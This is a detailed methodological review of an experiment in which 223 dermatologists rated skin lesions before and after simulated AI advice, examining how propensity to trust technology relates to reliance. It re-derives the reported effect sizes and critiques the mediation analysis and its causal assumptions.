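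There is even less evidence on age. Data from a class of students in their early twenties cannot show how the disposition changes over a career, and only five of the earlier studies of personality and trust in AI had participants who were over 40 on average, though many clinicians are older than that. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists with more medical experience reported less trust in the diagnostic program, but that is an attitude to one system. A senior dermatologist could readily trust technology in general and still doubt that a program assesses skin lesions as well as she does.

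### What surveys of clinicians measure

Most recent surveys of clinicians do not measure the disposition to trust technology. Cicin and Gürkan (2026) studied acceptance of AI in *How physicians embrace AI*. In 2023 they asked 414 physicians in Türkiye whether AI was useful and easy to use, whether they trusted it, and whether they intended to use it. Of these physicians, 71 per cent said their institutions did not use AI-based technologies. In *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence*, nurses rated statements such as "I would rely on AI without hesitation", which measures trust in AI. A nurse could reject that statement and still trust infusion pumps, monitors and most other technology.

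In *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists with experience of AI. Eleven described their general attitude to it as positive, but they often went straight on to discuss its future potential rather than its current state. A radiologist who thinks AI will be excellent in ten years might rate it highly in a survey but ignore its advice today.

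Of these studies of clinicians, only the one by Küper and colleagues used a questionnaire on trust in technology in general. Nobody can yet say with confidence which clinicians are most disposed to trust technology, or whether dermatologists differ from nurses or radiologists.

### From answers to behaviour

*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of about 30 years of research, finds that questionnaires are still the main way to measure trust in medical AI, although researchers increasingly measure behaviour too. Questionnaires are well suited to comparing people and finding how else high and low scorers differ. In *Trust in AI Revisited*, a survey of 97 employees of a Swiss bank, the performance of AI did not significantly predict trust in it, and the paper argues that people's dispositions may matter more. But when people rate both their disposition and their trust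 in the same survey, a habit of agreeing with statements can make the two look more closely related than they are.

Merritt concluded that users may be unable to report accurately why they trust a system as much as they do, and recommended measuring their implicit attitudes (automatic reactions they may not be aware of) as well as asking them directly.

A different questionnaire might come closer to predicting who misses errors. *Automation Induced Complacency Potential* tested ten new items with 475 people online and found two scales distinct from propensity to trust, one on using automation to reduce workload and one on monitoring it. Only the monitoring scale correlated significantly with complacency (r = −0.42), and the complacency was hypothetical. Still, a clinician who generally trusts technology may also believe in checking it, and a propensity score would not show that.

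Two dermatologists could both average 4 out of 5 on Jessup and colleagues' scale even if one accepts nearly everything a diagnostic program suggests and the other catches most of its errors. None of the items involves judging advice that might be wrong.

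## The experiment with 223 dermatologists

In the summer of 2023, Küper and colleagues measured propensity to trust technology and responses to right and wrong AI advice in 223 German dermatologists. Those with a greater propensity to trust technology tended to follow more of both the right and the wrong advice. Both effects were small, and most dermatologists ignored the AI most of the time.

### Twenty-four lesions and a simulated AI

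Most participants responded to a single email sent to every member of the German dermatologists' professional association. The study ran from 26 June to 25 September, and participants were unpaid. Of the 256 people who took part, 223 passed the attention checks. These 223 were 44 years old on average and had between 0 and 50 years of experience in dermatology, with a mean of 15.5.

Each dermatologist looked at images of 24 skin lesions and rated each lesion on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw the AI's rating beside their own and could change theirs. In the paper's example, the dermatologist starts at 70 and the AI's rating is 83.

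Küper and colleagues simulated the AI so that they could decide how often its advice was wrong. The advice was right about 19 lesions and wrong about 5. They told participants at the start that the AI was 80 per cent accurate, but did not reveal which advice had been wrong until the end of the task.

Each of the AI's ratings was a random distance, between 15 and 25 points, from one end of the scale, so a rating of 85 was no more likely to be right than a rating of 75. Apart from the lesion itself, nothing on the screen could help a dermatologist spot wrong advice. The experiment therefore could not show whether trusting people are better than others at telling right advice from wrong when the AI's output contains clues to its accuracy.

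The task came from *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022), in which 37 dermatologists said whether they would biopsy a lesion. The advice they received in that study came from a real image classifier, whose confidence was a fairly good guide to how often it was right.

The dermatologists answered the questionnaires after viewing the images because the trust items asked about the AI they had just used. Their scores for propensity to trust technology may therefore partly reflect how the session went.

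### How the scoring worked

An answer counted as right if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or at most 40 for a benign one. Answers from 41 to 60 counted as wrong for both, because earlier research suggested that people choose the middle of the scale when they are unsure.

Because of this rule, some of the first answers counted as wrong came from dermatologists who had not made up their minds, and some of the right answers counted as lost to wrong advice had only moved to the uncertain middle.

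The rule also makes some changes easier than others. Suppose a lesion is malignant and a dermatologist wrongly rates it 30 at first, while the AI rates it 80. She must reach 61 for her answer to count as corrected, a move of 31 points out of 50, or a weight of advice of 0.62. Now suppose she correctly rates it 70 at first and the AI wrongly rates it 20. Her answer stops counting as correct once she drops to 60, a weight of 0.2. The advice is 50 points from her first rating in both cases, but the wrong advice needs about a third of the influence to change whether her answer counts as correct.

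Unsure dermatologists have the opposite effect. A dermatologist who starts at 55 and sees correct advice of 80 needs to move only six points to count as corrected. The published counts do not separate unsure first answers from confident wrong ones, so it is unclear which effect was larger.

### What the dermatologists did with the advice

The 223 dermatologists each assessed 24 lesions, giving 5,352 cases. Each case fits one of eight patterns, depending on whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right.

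| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Cases | Share of all cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 | 10.15% | Stayed wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 | 0.06% | Became right despite wrong advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 | 23.26% | Did not take right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 | 2.60% | Corrected an error |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 1.53% | Lost a right answer |
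| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 | 9.10% | Kept a right answer |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | 0.11% | Became wrong despite right advice |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 | 53.20% | Stayed right |

Küper and colleagues use different labels, taken from an earlier classification. They call the 139 corrected errors "beneficial overreliance", although overreliance usually means following wrong advice.

The dermatologists' first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right in 1,384 cases (1,245 + 139). They corrected 139 of these errors, so their relative AI reliance was 139/1,384, or 10.0 per cent. Their first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong in 569 cases (82 + 487). They kept their right answer in 487 of these, so their relative self-reliance was 487/569, or 85.6 per cent.

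The dermatologists rarely changed their answers, and when they did, it was not because they could tell good advice from bad. Wrong advice from the AI overturned 14.4 per cent of their right answers, while right advice corrected only 10.0 per cent of their wrong ones. Küper and colleagues write that physicians seem good at maintaining their own decisions, but this is not a sign of good judgment here, since the dermatologists also kept most of their wrong answers when the AI was right.

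Chance would produce a gap of 4.4 points less than once in a hundred times if the cases were independent, but each dermatologist and each image contributed many cases, so the gap is less certain than that. The scoring rule may also explain part of it. The safest conclusion is that these counts contain no sign of discernment.

Measured by weight of advice, however, the dermatologists moved slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice. Both averages round to 0.1, but the difference was statistically significant. Küper and colleagues took this as evidence that the dermatologists could distinguish right from wrong advice to some extent.

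The two results are compatible because weight of advice also includes cases in which the AI agreed with the dermatologist. If a dermatologist starts at 70, sees the AI's 83 and moves to 80, her weight of advice is 10/13, or 0.77, although her diagnosis has not changed. Such agreement was common when the advice was right, because 67 per cent of first answers in those cases were already right. When the advice was wrong, the two could agree only if the dermatologist's first answer was also wrong, as it was in at most 49 per cent of cases. The higher weight for right advice could therefore come from dermatologists becoming surer of diagnoses they had already made.

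The counts also show how accuracy changed:

| Advice | Cases | Right at first | Right at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4,237 | 67.3% | 70.5% | +3.1 points |
| Wrong | 1,115 | 51.0% | 43.9% | −7.1 points |
| All | 5,352 | 63.9% | 64.9% | +1.0 point |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy per case more than twice as much as right advice raised it. Overall accuracy still rose because right advice was nearly four times as common. With advice, individual dermatologists got anywhere from two fewer to four more lesions right out of 24.

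A dermatologist who copied the AI every time would have been right in 79 per cent of cases. The participants knew that the AI was about 80 per cent accurate, but without feedback they may not have realised that their own accuracy on these images was only 64 per cent. The main problem in this experiment was therefore underreliance, so being readier to follow advice could be an advantage.

Vodrahalli and colleagues found a larger benefit. Accuracy rose from 67.6 to 74.0 per cent among dermatologists who received advice labelled as coming from an AI. Their participants had less experience, 8.6 years on average, and their classifier's confidence was informative. Either difference might explain the larger gain, but the two studies also used different lesions and the earlier one was much smaller.

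The count of 82 lost answers also excludes any harm in the 543 cases where the first answer, the advice and the final answer were all wrong. In some of these, the advice may have led an unsure dermatologist to settle on a wrong diagnosis or made her more confident in a mistake.

### Correcting the reported effect sizes

Küper and colleagues report the one-point rise in accuracy as an effect of d = 4.5, which is almost certainly a mistake. Cohen's d measures a difference in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, so 4.5 would be enormous.

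When the same people are measured twice, d can be calculated from the test statistic t and the number of people n. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the formula:

d = t / √n

With t = −3.3 and n = 223, the effect size is 3.3/√223, or about 0.22. The figure of 4.5 matches the standard deviation of the change in accuracy, which was 4.5 percentage points. Dividing the average change of 1.0 point by that standard deviation also gives 0.22.

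The statistics program, SPSS, may have caused the confusion. Since version 27, it has printed a standard deviation called the "Standardizer" beside the effect size, and SPSS Tutorials predicted in a review of that version that users would often report the wrong number. Küper and colleagues used version 28. The 4.5 already appears in the abstract of their March 2024 preprint.

The same mistake probably affects the reported difference in weight of advice between right and wrong advice. The paper gives t = 4.2 and d = 0.1, but the formula gives d = 0.28. If 0.1 is really the standard deviation, the difference was about 0.03.

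These corrections don't change the significance tests, but they mean that the AI's benefit was small and that the difference between right and wrong advice, though still modest, was larger than the paper suggests.

### The effect of propensity to trust technology

Küper and colleagues used a mediation model, in which propensity to trust technology affects trust in the study's AI, and that trust affects reliance on it. The model alone doesn't show whether trust plays this causal role. The results below cover only the part of propensity's effect on reliance that runs through trust.

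One point on the questionnaire's five-point scale is roughly the difference between being neutral about its statements and agreeing with them. By way of trust, one extra point went with:

- a weight of advice 0.024 higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.008 to 0.042)
- relative AI reliance 0.025 higher (0.009 to 0.044)
- relative self-reliance 0.030 lower (−0.056 to −0.007)

These numbers are small in absolute terms but larger relative to the averages. If the average dermatologist corrects 10.0 per cent of her errors when the AI is right, a colleague who scores one point higher on the scale would correct about 12.5 per cent of his, which is about a quarter more. He would also abandon 17.4 per cent of his right answers after wrong advice, compared with her 14.4 per cent, which is about a fifth more.

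The signal detection model can show whether this reflects a lower threshold or better discrimination. For the average dermatologist, the two rates give a d′ of −0.22 and a criterion c of 1.17. For the more trusting colleague, d′ is −0.21 and c is 1.04. His ability to tell right advice from wrong is almost the same, but his threshold for accepting either is lower, as the gullibility prediction implies.

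The negative d′ values should not be taken literally, because they depend on the scoring rule and the difficulty of the images. The difference in d′ between the two dermatologists is more informative. Even if the true effects were at the least or most favourable ends of both confidence intervals, this difference would be less than 0.2 in either direction. The disposition is therefore unlikely to improve discernment much through its effect on trust. It could still affect discernment directly, which these figures don't take into account.

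Individual scores were also very imprecise. On average, each dermatologist had only 2.6 cases in which they answered correctly at first and then received wrong advice, and 6.2 in which they answered wrongly at first and then received right advice. Someone with two cases of the first kind could score only 0, 0.5 or 1 on relative self-reliance. This imprecision helps explain why the confidence intervals are so wide, though it does not necessarily bias the average effect.

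### Medical experience and the other traits

Küper and colleagues tested medical experience and three other traits in the same way: affinity for technology (a liking for exploring technical systems in depth), control beliefs (confidence in one's ability to master technology) and need for cognition (enjoyment of hard thinking). The table gives their effects through trust, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

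| Characteristic | Unit | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust technology | 1 point of 5 | +0.025 (0.009 to 0.044) | −0.030 (−0.056 to −0.007) |
| Medical experience | 1 year | −0.001 (−0.002 to −0.001) | +0.001 (0.001 to 0.003) |
| Affinity for technology | 1 point of 6 | +0.003 (−0.004 to 0.010) | −0.004 (−0.014 to 0.005) |
| Control beliefs | 1 point of 5 | +0.002 (−0.006 to 0.012) | −0.003 (−0.016 to 0.008) |
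| Need for cognition | 1 point of 5 | −0.003 (−0.014 to 0.006) | +0.004 (−0.009 to 0.019) |

Experience had the opposite effect to propensity to trust. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and followed less of its advice, both right and wrong. The effect of one year looks negligible, but 20 years would lower relative AI reliance by about 0.02, nearly as much as one point of propensity to trust raises it. Because the published figure is rounded, the 20-year effect could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03.

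The experienced dermatologists had little reason to be so self-reliant on this task, because years of experience did not correlate significantly with accuracy before or after the advice. Those with more than five years of experience were right in 64.1 per cent of cases before the advice and 65.2 per cent after it, compared with 63.5 and 64.3 per cent for those with five years or less. The experienced dermatologists were less swayed by wrong advice mainly because they were less responsive to advice in general.

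Vodrahalli and colleagues also found that more experienced dermatologists were less likely to change their answers after seeing advice. When they did change an answer, experience had no clear effect on the size of the change.

Confidence in the first answer predicted performance better than experience did. Küper and colleagues counted an answer as confident if it lay within 20 points of either end of the scale. Confident dermatologists tended to be more accurate and were less likely to give up right answers when the AI was wrong. But confidence did not significantly change the relationship between trust and reliance.

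The three remaining traits, including affinity for technology, had no significant effect on trust or reliance. People who enjoy technology might be expected to follow it more, but a dermatologist who likes exploring software may also know a lot about how it fails. The confidence intervals for affinity and control beliefs include small effects, but their upper limits for relative AI reliance, 0.010 and 0.012, are well below the estimate of 0.025 for propensity to trust.

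Need for cognition may have had little chance to matter because the AI gave only a number, so dermatologists who enjoy thinking had no reasoning to examine. Küper and colleagues suggest that the trait might matter more with a system that explains its advice.

The researchers had planned to test all the characteristics together in one model, but it fitted the data poorly, so they analysed each one separately. The estimate for propensity to trust therefore doesn't adjust for experience. If younger dermatologists trust technology more, some of the apparent effect of that trust could be due to their having less experience.

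### Gains against losses

Whether a trusting disposition helps or harms accuracy depends partly on how often the clinician is wrong when the AI is right, and how often the reverse happens. A trusting disposition had a larger effect on right answers lost (0.030) than on errors corrected (0.025), but the dermatologists had many more errors to correct.

The following calculation is illustrative. It treats the estimates as exact and assumes that the disposition causes the differences. In 10,000 cases like those in the experiment, one extra point on the scale would mean:

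extra errors corrected = 10,000 × (1,384 / 5,352) × 0.025 ≈ 65

extra right answers lost = 10,000 × (569 / 5,352) × 0.030 ≈ 32

The more trusting dermatologist would gain about two right answers for each one she lost, a net gain of 33 in 10,000, or a third of a percentage point. The confidence intervals run from 23 to 114 for extra corrections and from 7 to 60 for extra losses, so the net effect could also be a loss.

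The balance also depends on how accurate the AI is. Let p be the share of cases in which it is right. When the advice was right, 32.7 per cent of first answers were wrong, and when the advice was wrong, 51.0 per cent were right. Gains and losses are equal when:

p × 0.327 × 0.025 = (1 − p) × 0.510 × 0.030

This gives a p of about 0.65, so the trusting dermatologist gains more than she loses only when the AI is right more than 65 per cent of the time.

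The break-even point of 65 per cent is specific to these images. The lesions on which the AI was wrong happened to be difficult, so the dermatologists had fewer right answers that its advice could change. If they had initially been right about 67.3 per cent of these lesions, as they were about the others, the break-even point would be 71 per cent. It would also change with a different group of clinicians, because experts who are nearly always right make few errors for an AI to correct and have many right answers that wrong advice could change.

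### A missed melanoma and a needless biopsy

The calculation gives every diagnosis the same weight, which is hard to defend for skin cancer. Calling a harmless mole malignant usually leads to an unnecessary biopsy, while calling a melanoma benign can let a dangerous cancer grow.

Doctors express this trade-off as a threshold, the lowest risk of melanoma at which they would do a biopsy. A dermatologist who would biopsy any lesion with at least a 5 per cent chance of being melanoma treats one missed melanoma as equal to 95/5 = 19 needless biopsies. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*, considered thresholds from 2 to 20 per cent relevant. At 2 per cent, one missed melanoma counts as much as 49 needless biopsies, and at 20 per cent as much as four.

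German practice fits a strong preference for avoiding missed melanomas. Schreieder, Zenderowski and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Patient's Age and Physician's Professional Background*, examined 118,668 moles and melanomas that doctors had removed or biopsied between 2004 and 2013. Office-based dermatologists removed 22.3 lesions for every melanoma they found, compared with 8.0 for dermatologists at the university hospital, whose patients other doctors had already selected. Doctors may have removed some of the moles for other reasons, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how dermatologists weigh missed melanomas against unnecessary removals.

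With a weight of 19, the result depends on which lesions the extra gains and losses involve. If melanomas make up the same share of both, the trusting dermatologist's gains are still about twice her losses. But if a tenth of her 65 extra corrections were melanomas she would have missed, and the rest were needless biopsies avoided, she would do more harm than good once melanomas made up more than about 26 per cent of the 32 right answers she lost. The published table does not separate malignant from benign lesions, so the experiment cannot show whether her trust does more good than harm.

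In a clinic, the harm from trusting an AI too much would depend on the kind of mistakes it usually makes. At its main setting, the program that Marchetti and colleagues tested missed 3 of 95 melanomas but gave false alarms on 318 of 508 other lesions. If a dermatologist trusted it too much, her mistakes would mostly be needless biopsies. A program that gave fewer false alarms but missed more cancers would be much more dangerous for her patients, even if its overall accuracy were higher.

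The weight is also open to dispute. Schreieder and colleagues note that needless procedures can cause anxiety, infection and nerve damage, that some early melanomas pose little threat to life, and that researchers still debate how much early detection reduces deaths.

Finally, a change in rating does not always change what happens to the patient. Suppose a dermatologist lowers her rating of a melanoma from 70 to 35 after wrong advice. The experiment counts this as a change from right to wrong, but if she means a 35 per cent chance of cancer, she would still do a biopsy. Conversely, lowering the rating from 10 to 2 might lead her to cancel a biopsy, but the experiment would count her as wrong both times.

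### Difficult images, no patients and no explanations

Küper and colleagues chose the five lesions for wrong advice at random, without controlling for difficulty. These lesions were much harder than the others. Dermatologists' first answers were right 51.0 per cent of the time on them, compared with 67.3 per cent on the rest. A gap that large would be almost impossible if each dermatologist had received a separate random selection, so the AI was probably wrong about the same few lesions for everyone.

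This weakens the comparison between right and wrong advice. People are usually less sure about difficult images and may change their answers more easily, whatever the advice. The difficulty of the lesions could therefore explain some of the 14.4 per cent of right answers that participants changed after wrong advice. The figure may also rest on only five images, and a different five could have produced a different rate. Recruiting more dermatologists would not solve this. A better design would give each lesion right advice for some participants and wrong advice for others.

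The dermatologists also had much less information than they would have in a clinic. They could not ask whether a mole had changed or compare it with the patient's other moles. Marchetti and colleagues recorded why dermatologists decided to biopsy 603 lesions, and in 337 cases the reasons included a change the dermatologist had noticed, which a single image cannot show. With a patient in the room, dermatologists might have more reason to reject wrong advice, and their disposition to trust technology might matter less.

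The stakes were also different, since no patient would suffer from a mistake and nobody was paid for being right. The participants were volunteers who had answered one email about a study of AI, so the sample may be missing dermatologists with no interest in the subject.

The AI's advice was a rating with no explanation. A real system might highlight part of the lesion or show similar cases, which could help a trusting dermatologist notice an error or could make a wrong answer more persuasive.

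## Does self-reported trust explain the link?

Küper and colleagues concluded that a disposition to trust technology makes dermatologists trust the particular AI more, and that this trust leads them to follow its advice. They used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of one variable on another into an indirect effect that runs through a third variable and a direct effect that does not (Chetty and Imai, 2025, *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms*). The split has a causal meaning only if the causes run in the order the researchers assumed, but the dermatologists reported their trust after making their decisions.

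### The arithmetic of mediation

Let D be a dermatologist's disposition score, T her trust in the AI and R her reliance on it. The analysis fits three regressions:

T = i₁ + aD + error

R = i₂ + c′D + bT + error

R = i₃ + cD + error

The i terms are constants. Path a is the extra trust that goes with one extra point of disposition. Path b is the difference in reliance between two dermatologists with the same disposition whose trust differs by one point. The direct effect, c′, is the difference in reliance between two dermatologists who trust the AI equally but differ by one point in disposition. The total effect, c, is the difference in reliance that goes with one extra point of disposition when trust is left out of the model. Substituting the first equation into the second gives c = c′ + ab, where ab is the indirect effect.

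Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.05 and c′ is 0.01. A dermatologist who scores one point higher on disposition trusts the AI half a point more, which adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to her weight of advice. The direct effect adds 0.01, for a total of 0.035.

In the real data, the indirect effect on weight of advice was 0.024. Weight of advice rose by 0.05 for each extra point of trust, but that estimate did not hold disposition constant. If b is close to 0.05, a must be about 0.024/0.05 = 0.48. a should be the same whichever measure of reliance is used, and the same division gives similar values for the other two: 0.025/0.05 = 0.50 for relative AI reliance and 0.030/0.07 = 0.43 for relative self-reliance. One extra point of disposition therefore went with roughly half a point more trust in the AI.

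Küper and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate the precision of the indirect effect. A computer draws 223 dermatologists at random from the original 223, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and calculates ab for the new group. It repeats this 5,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the confidence interval, and because it excludes zero, the effect counts as significant. Since every calculation uses the same equations, the interval accounts for chance in who took part but not for the possibility that the equations have cause and effect the wrong way round.

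### What "full mediation" asserts

Küper and colleagues describe the result for weight of advice as full mediation, meaning that c′ is zero and the disposition affects reliance only through trust in this AI. A technology enthusiast and a sceptic who trusted the AI equally would then follow it equally, and a hospital that knew how much each doctor trusted it could ignore their dispositions. For medical experience, Küper and colleagues found only partial mediation, so experienced dermatologists followed the advice less than their lower trust would predict.

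A significant indirect effect does not establish full mediation, because it does not measure the direct effect, c′. Even a non-significant c′ would be weak evidence of full mediation. The slope of 0.05 for trust has a t of 3.7, which implies a standard error of about 0.0135. If the dermatologists differed about as much in disposition as in trust, the standard error of c′ would be at least similar, and its 95 per cent interval would extend roughly 0.026 in each direction. The study could therefore easily miss a direct effect as large as the indirect one.

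### How much of the variation trust explains

The paper overstates how closely trust and reliance are related. It reports that trust explained 24.1 per cent of the variance in relative AI reliance and 21 per cent of the variance in relative self-reliance. Its own test statistics imply much less. For a regression with one predictor, the share of variance explained is

R² = F / (F + residual degrees of freedom)

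With the published F values and 222 degrees of freedom, this gives:

| Measure of reliance | F | Calculation | R² | R | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 13.6 | 13.6 / 235.6 | 5.8% | 0.24 | 5.8% |
| Relative AI reliance | 13.9 | 13.9 / 235.9 | 5.9% | 0.24 | 24.1% |
| Relative self-reliance | 10.2 | 10.2 / 232.2 | 4.4% | 0.21 | 21% |

The first published figure is right. The other two match R, the correlation, rather than R², probably because someone copied them from the wrong column of the output. A model that predicted weight of advice from trust, confidence and their interaction has a similar problem. The paper reports that it explains 25 per cent of the variance, but an F of 6.3 with 3 and 219 degrees of freedom implies about 8 per cent.

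The error affects the paper's interpretation, because its discussion cites the 24.1 per cent as a sign that trust plays a crucial role. If both scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.24 would give a dermatologist in the top half for trust about a 58 per cent chance of being in the top half for relative AI reliance. Trust may matter more than this suggests, because basing reliance scores on so few cases weakens any correlation with them. The indirect effects and their intervals don't depend on the mistaken percentages.

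### When the dermatologists rated their trust

Regression cannot establish causal order. The textbook chapter *9.6 Criticisms of Mediation* calls that order purely an assumption, which is plausible only if the timing of the variables fits and they have no common causes. In this experiment, participants answered the five trust questions after making all 24 decisions, which makes it less plausible that the trust they reported influenced those decisions.

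The dermatologists could have answered similar questions earlier, since people can evidently report trust in a diagnostic program before they have used it. The five items appear to be the short form of a 30-item questionnaire that Wischnewski, Beisemann and colleagues (2024) present in *Trust in automated systems as a multidimensional psychological construct*. In the questionnaire's main test, 883 people rated fictional systems, one of which detected skin cancer, from written descriptions.

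Because participants rated their trust last, their reliance on the AI may have shaped those ratings. A dermatologist who has moved her slider towards the AI's rating a dozen times may conclude that she must trust it, while a colleague who ignored it may say he doesn't trust it to justify his choice. Agreement with the AI could also raise trust without any reliance. Raees and Papangelis note that people may put high trust in a system that agrees with them without properly assessing its advice.

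Reverse causation can even produce a significant indirect effect when disposition and reliance are unrelated. Suppose that disposition and following advice both raise reported trust, but dermatologists disposed to trust technology follow no more advice than sceptics. Among dermatologists who report the same trust, the sceptics will on average have followed more advice, because their trust must have come from something other than disposition. Holding trust constant therefore makes disposition appear to reduce reliance. The analysis might give an indirect effect of +0.024, a direct effect of −0.024 and a total effect of zero. With a standard error of 0.0135 or more, that direct effect would probably not be significant, and a careless reader could mistake the result for full mediation.

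The total effect is therefore as important as the indirect one. Küper and colleagues write that the disposition had a significant positive influence on reliance, which counts against this extreme case when reliance is measured as weight of advice. But they report only indirect effects for relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, so the finding that trusting dermatologists abandon more right answers after wrong advice depends heavily on the assumed order.

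Küper and colleagues also do not say whether the dermatologists rated their trust in the AI before or after being told which advice had been wrong. If they rated it afterward, the net effect on the link between trust and reliance could go either way. A dermatologist who had just learned that the AI had misled her might have rated it lower, which would weaken the link, while one who learned that it had corrected her might have rated it higher, which would strengthen it.

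### Common causes of trust and reliance

Even with the right order, something else could raise both trust and reliance. *Three Mediation Stories Three Analytic Strategies* (2018) illustrates this with a housing example. Moving to an affluent neighbourhood might reduce depression by reducing exposure to violence, but people exposed to violence may also differ from others in ways that affect depression. The usual calculation also works badly if exposure does more harm to people who stay than to people who move. For the dermatologists, the equivalent would be trust changing sceptics' behaviour more than enthusiasts'.

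For ab to measure a causal effect, the analysis must include every important common cause of disposition and trust, of disposition and reliance, and of trust and reliance. The model for disposition leaves out medical experience, which is linked to both trust and reliance. Some of path b therefore probably reflects the difference between junior and senior dermatologists, and some of path a may too.

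Diagnostic confidence is another possible explanation. A dermatologist who is unsure of her own readings has good reason to rely on a program and may also report more trust in it. Küper and colleagues found that less confident participants trusted the AI more and gave its advice more weight. But confidence, at least as they measured it, cannot explain the whole link. Trust, confidence and their interaction together accounted for about 8 per cent of the variance in weight of advice, so confidence alone can correlate with weight of advice at no more than √0.08, or 0.28. To produce the observed correlation of 0.24 between trust and weight of advice, confidence would need to correlate with trust at about 0.86, which is implausible for such different measures. Confidence also had no significant relationship with relative AI reliance, which trust did predict. However, the yes-or-no measure of confidence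 was crude, and a direct question might have shown a stronger connection.

A habit of agreeing with questionnaire items could also link disposition to trust, because both questionnaires asked for agreement with statements. People with this habit might go along with an AI's suggestions too, which would raise all three scores. The questionnaires on affinity for technology and control beliefs also used agreement scales, so a strong habit of agreeing should have linked them to trust as well. But trust rose by only 0.055 points for each point of affinity and 0.045 for each point of control beliefs, and neither slope was significant. This comparison is not conclusive, because items worded in the opposite direction can cancel out the habit, but it suggests that the habit explains little of the half-point slope for disposition.

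Other common causes may have gone unmeasured. *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search* describes the strong, untestable assumptions needed to identify a causal mechanism and provides a way to check how sensitive a result is to their failure. A simpler check, leaving disposition aside, is to calculate how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to correlate with both trust and weight of advice to explain the link. If trust had no effect and the factor correlated equally with both, each correlation would need to be 0.49, since 0.49² is 0.24, the observed correlation. Correlations of 0.36 would be enough to make the remaining link non-significant. Few single traits are that strongly related to behaviour, but several weaker ones, such as experience, confidence and tiredness, could together be enough.

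### The planned model that did not fit

Küper and colleagues had planned to analyse all five personal characteristics, confidence and reliance together in a structural equation model, a set of regressions fitted at the same time. They registered this plan on 23 June 2023, three days before recruitment began. A structural equation model allows some connections between variables and rules out others, so it predicts a pattern of correlations that researchers can compare with the data.

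The model passed two of the standard checks and failed two. Its standardised root mean square residual was 0.03, below the limit of 0.08, and its comparative fit index was 0.96, above the minimum of 0.90. But its root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) was 0.15, above the limit of 0.08, and its chi-square of 12.3 was too high. The researchers therefore rejected the model.

The two failing figures do not agree with each other. The usual formula is

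RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

With the reported 5 degrees of freedom and 223 people, a chi-square of 12.3 gives an RMSEA of 0.081, barely over the limit. With 2 degrees of freedom it gives 0.15, the published value. One of the numbers is probably a misprint, so the planned model may have failed either narrowly or clearly. A correct model would produce a chi-square this large about 3 per cent of the time with 5 degrees of freedom, but only 0.2 per cent with 2.

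Küper and colleagues switched to separate mediation analyses, and in doing so lost their only test of whether the assumed structure matched the data. A mediation model with three variables uses three paths to reproduce three correlations, so it fits any data perfectly. A model in which reliance causes trust would fit just as well. The lost test would not have settled the causal order anyway, because models with reversed arrows often fit equally well.

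Changing the plan after seeing the data can also produce false positives, but that is a smaller concern here. The researchers tested 15 indirect effects (five characteristics on each of three measures of reliance). About one would be significant by chance alone, but six were, all for disposition or experience.

### The case for the causal reading

Theory supports the order that Küper and colleagues assumed. Lee and See put attitudes before behaviour, and Hoff and Bashir put the disposition to trust before any contact with the system. A dermatologist in her forties has had decades to form a view of technology, and 24 images are unlikely to change it. Scholz and colleagues also found that scores on a similar scale were stable over a year. The session may still have influenced her questionnaire answers, but probably only slightly.

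The numbers also rule out the simplest reversed account, in which disposition affects reliance and reliance alone produces trust. In that case, disposition and trust could correlate at no more than 0.24, the correlation between reliance and trust. If disposition and trust scores varied about equally, the half-point slope implies a correlation closer to 0.45. Most of the connection between them must therefore arise in some other way, and the natural explanation is that people who trust technology tend to trust a new piece of it.

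A late trust rating can also be a reasonable stand-in for trust during the task. The dermatologists received no feedback while they worked, so they learned little that would change their opinion of the AI, apart from how often it agreed with them. Someone who trusted it at the twentieth image probably also trusted it at the fifth.

The evidence that disposition affects trust is therefore fairly strong. The evidence that trust affects reliance is weaker, because reliance could also affect trust and because the analysis left out experience. Trust probably explains some of the disposition's influence on reliance, but perhaps less than the published estimate, and little evidence supports the claim that it explains all of it.

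### An experiment that would settle it

A better study would measure clinicians' propensity to trust technology several weeks before the task, in a survey that doesn't mention diagnostic AI, so that a good or bad session couldn't affect their answers. Researchers can't assign this propensity at random, so they would also record experience, unaided accuracy and confidence to adjust for common causes.

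Researchers can, however, use random assignment to change trust. Dermatologists might be randomly assigned to read a true account of either the program's successes or its failures in earlier testing, with half in each group. Both groups would know its overall accuracy and see identical advice. They would rate their trust before seeing the first lesion and learn about the AI's errors only after the last questionnaire. If the favourable account raised both trust and reliance, reliance could not have caused the difference in trust.

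That would still leave some doubt about the mechanism. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (Bullock, Green and Ha, 2010) argues that mediation analyses of non-experimental data are likely to be biased, and that even experiments cannot remove every threat to their conclusions. An account of the program's failures might make dermatologists trust it less, but it might also make them examine the images more carefully, which could change their answers. Researchers could guard against this by raising trust in two unrelated ways, for example with the testing record in one group and a respected colleague's recommendation in another. If a one-point increase in trust changed reliance by the same amount in both groups, trust itself would be the more likely cause.

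Such a study would need far more dermatologists. If the whole correlation of 0.24 were causal, raising trust by one standard deviation would raise reliance by 0.24 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 270 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. If the accounts changed trust by only half a standard deviation, it would need about 1,100 in each group. Küper and colleagues recruited only 256 participants after emailing a whole national association.

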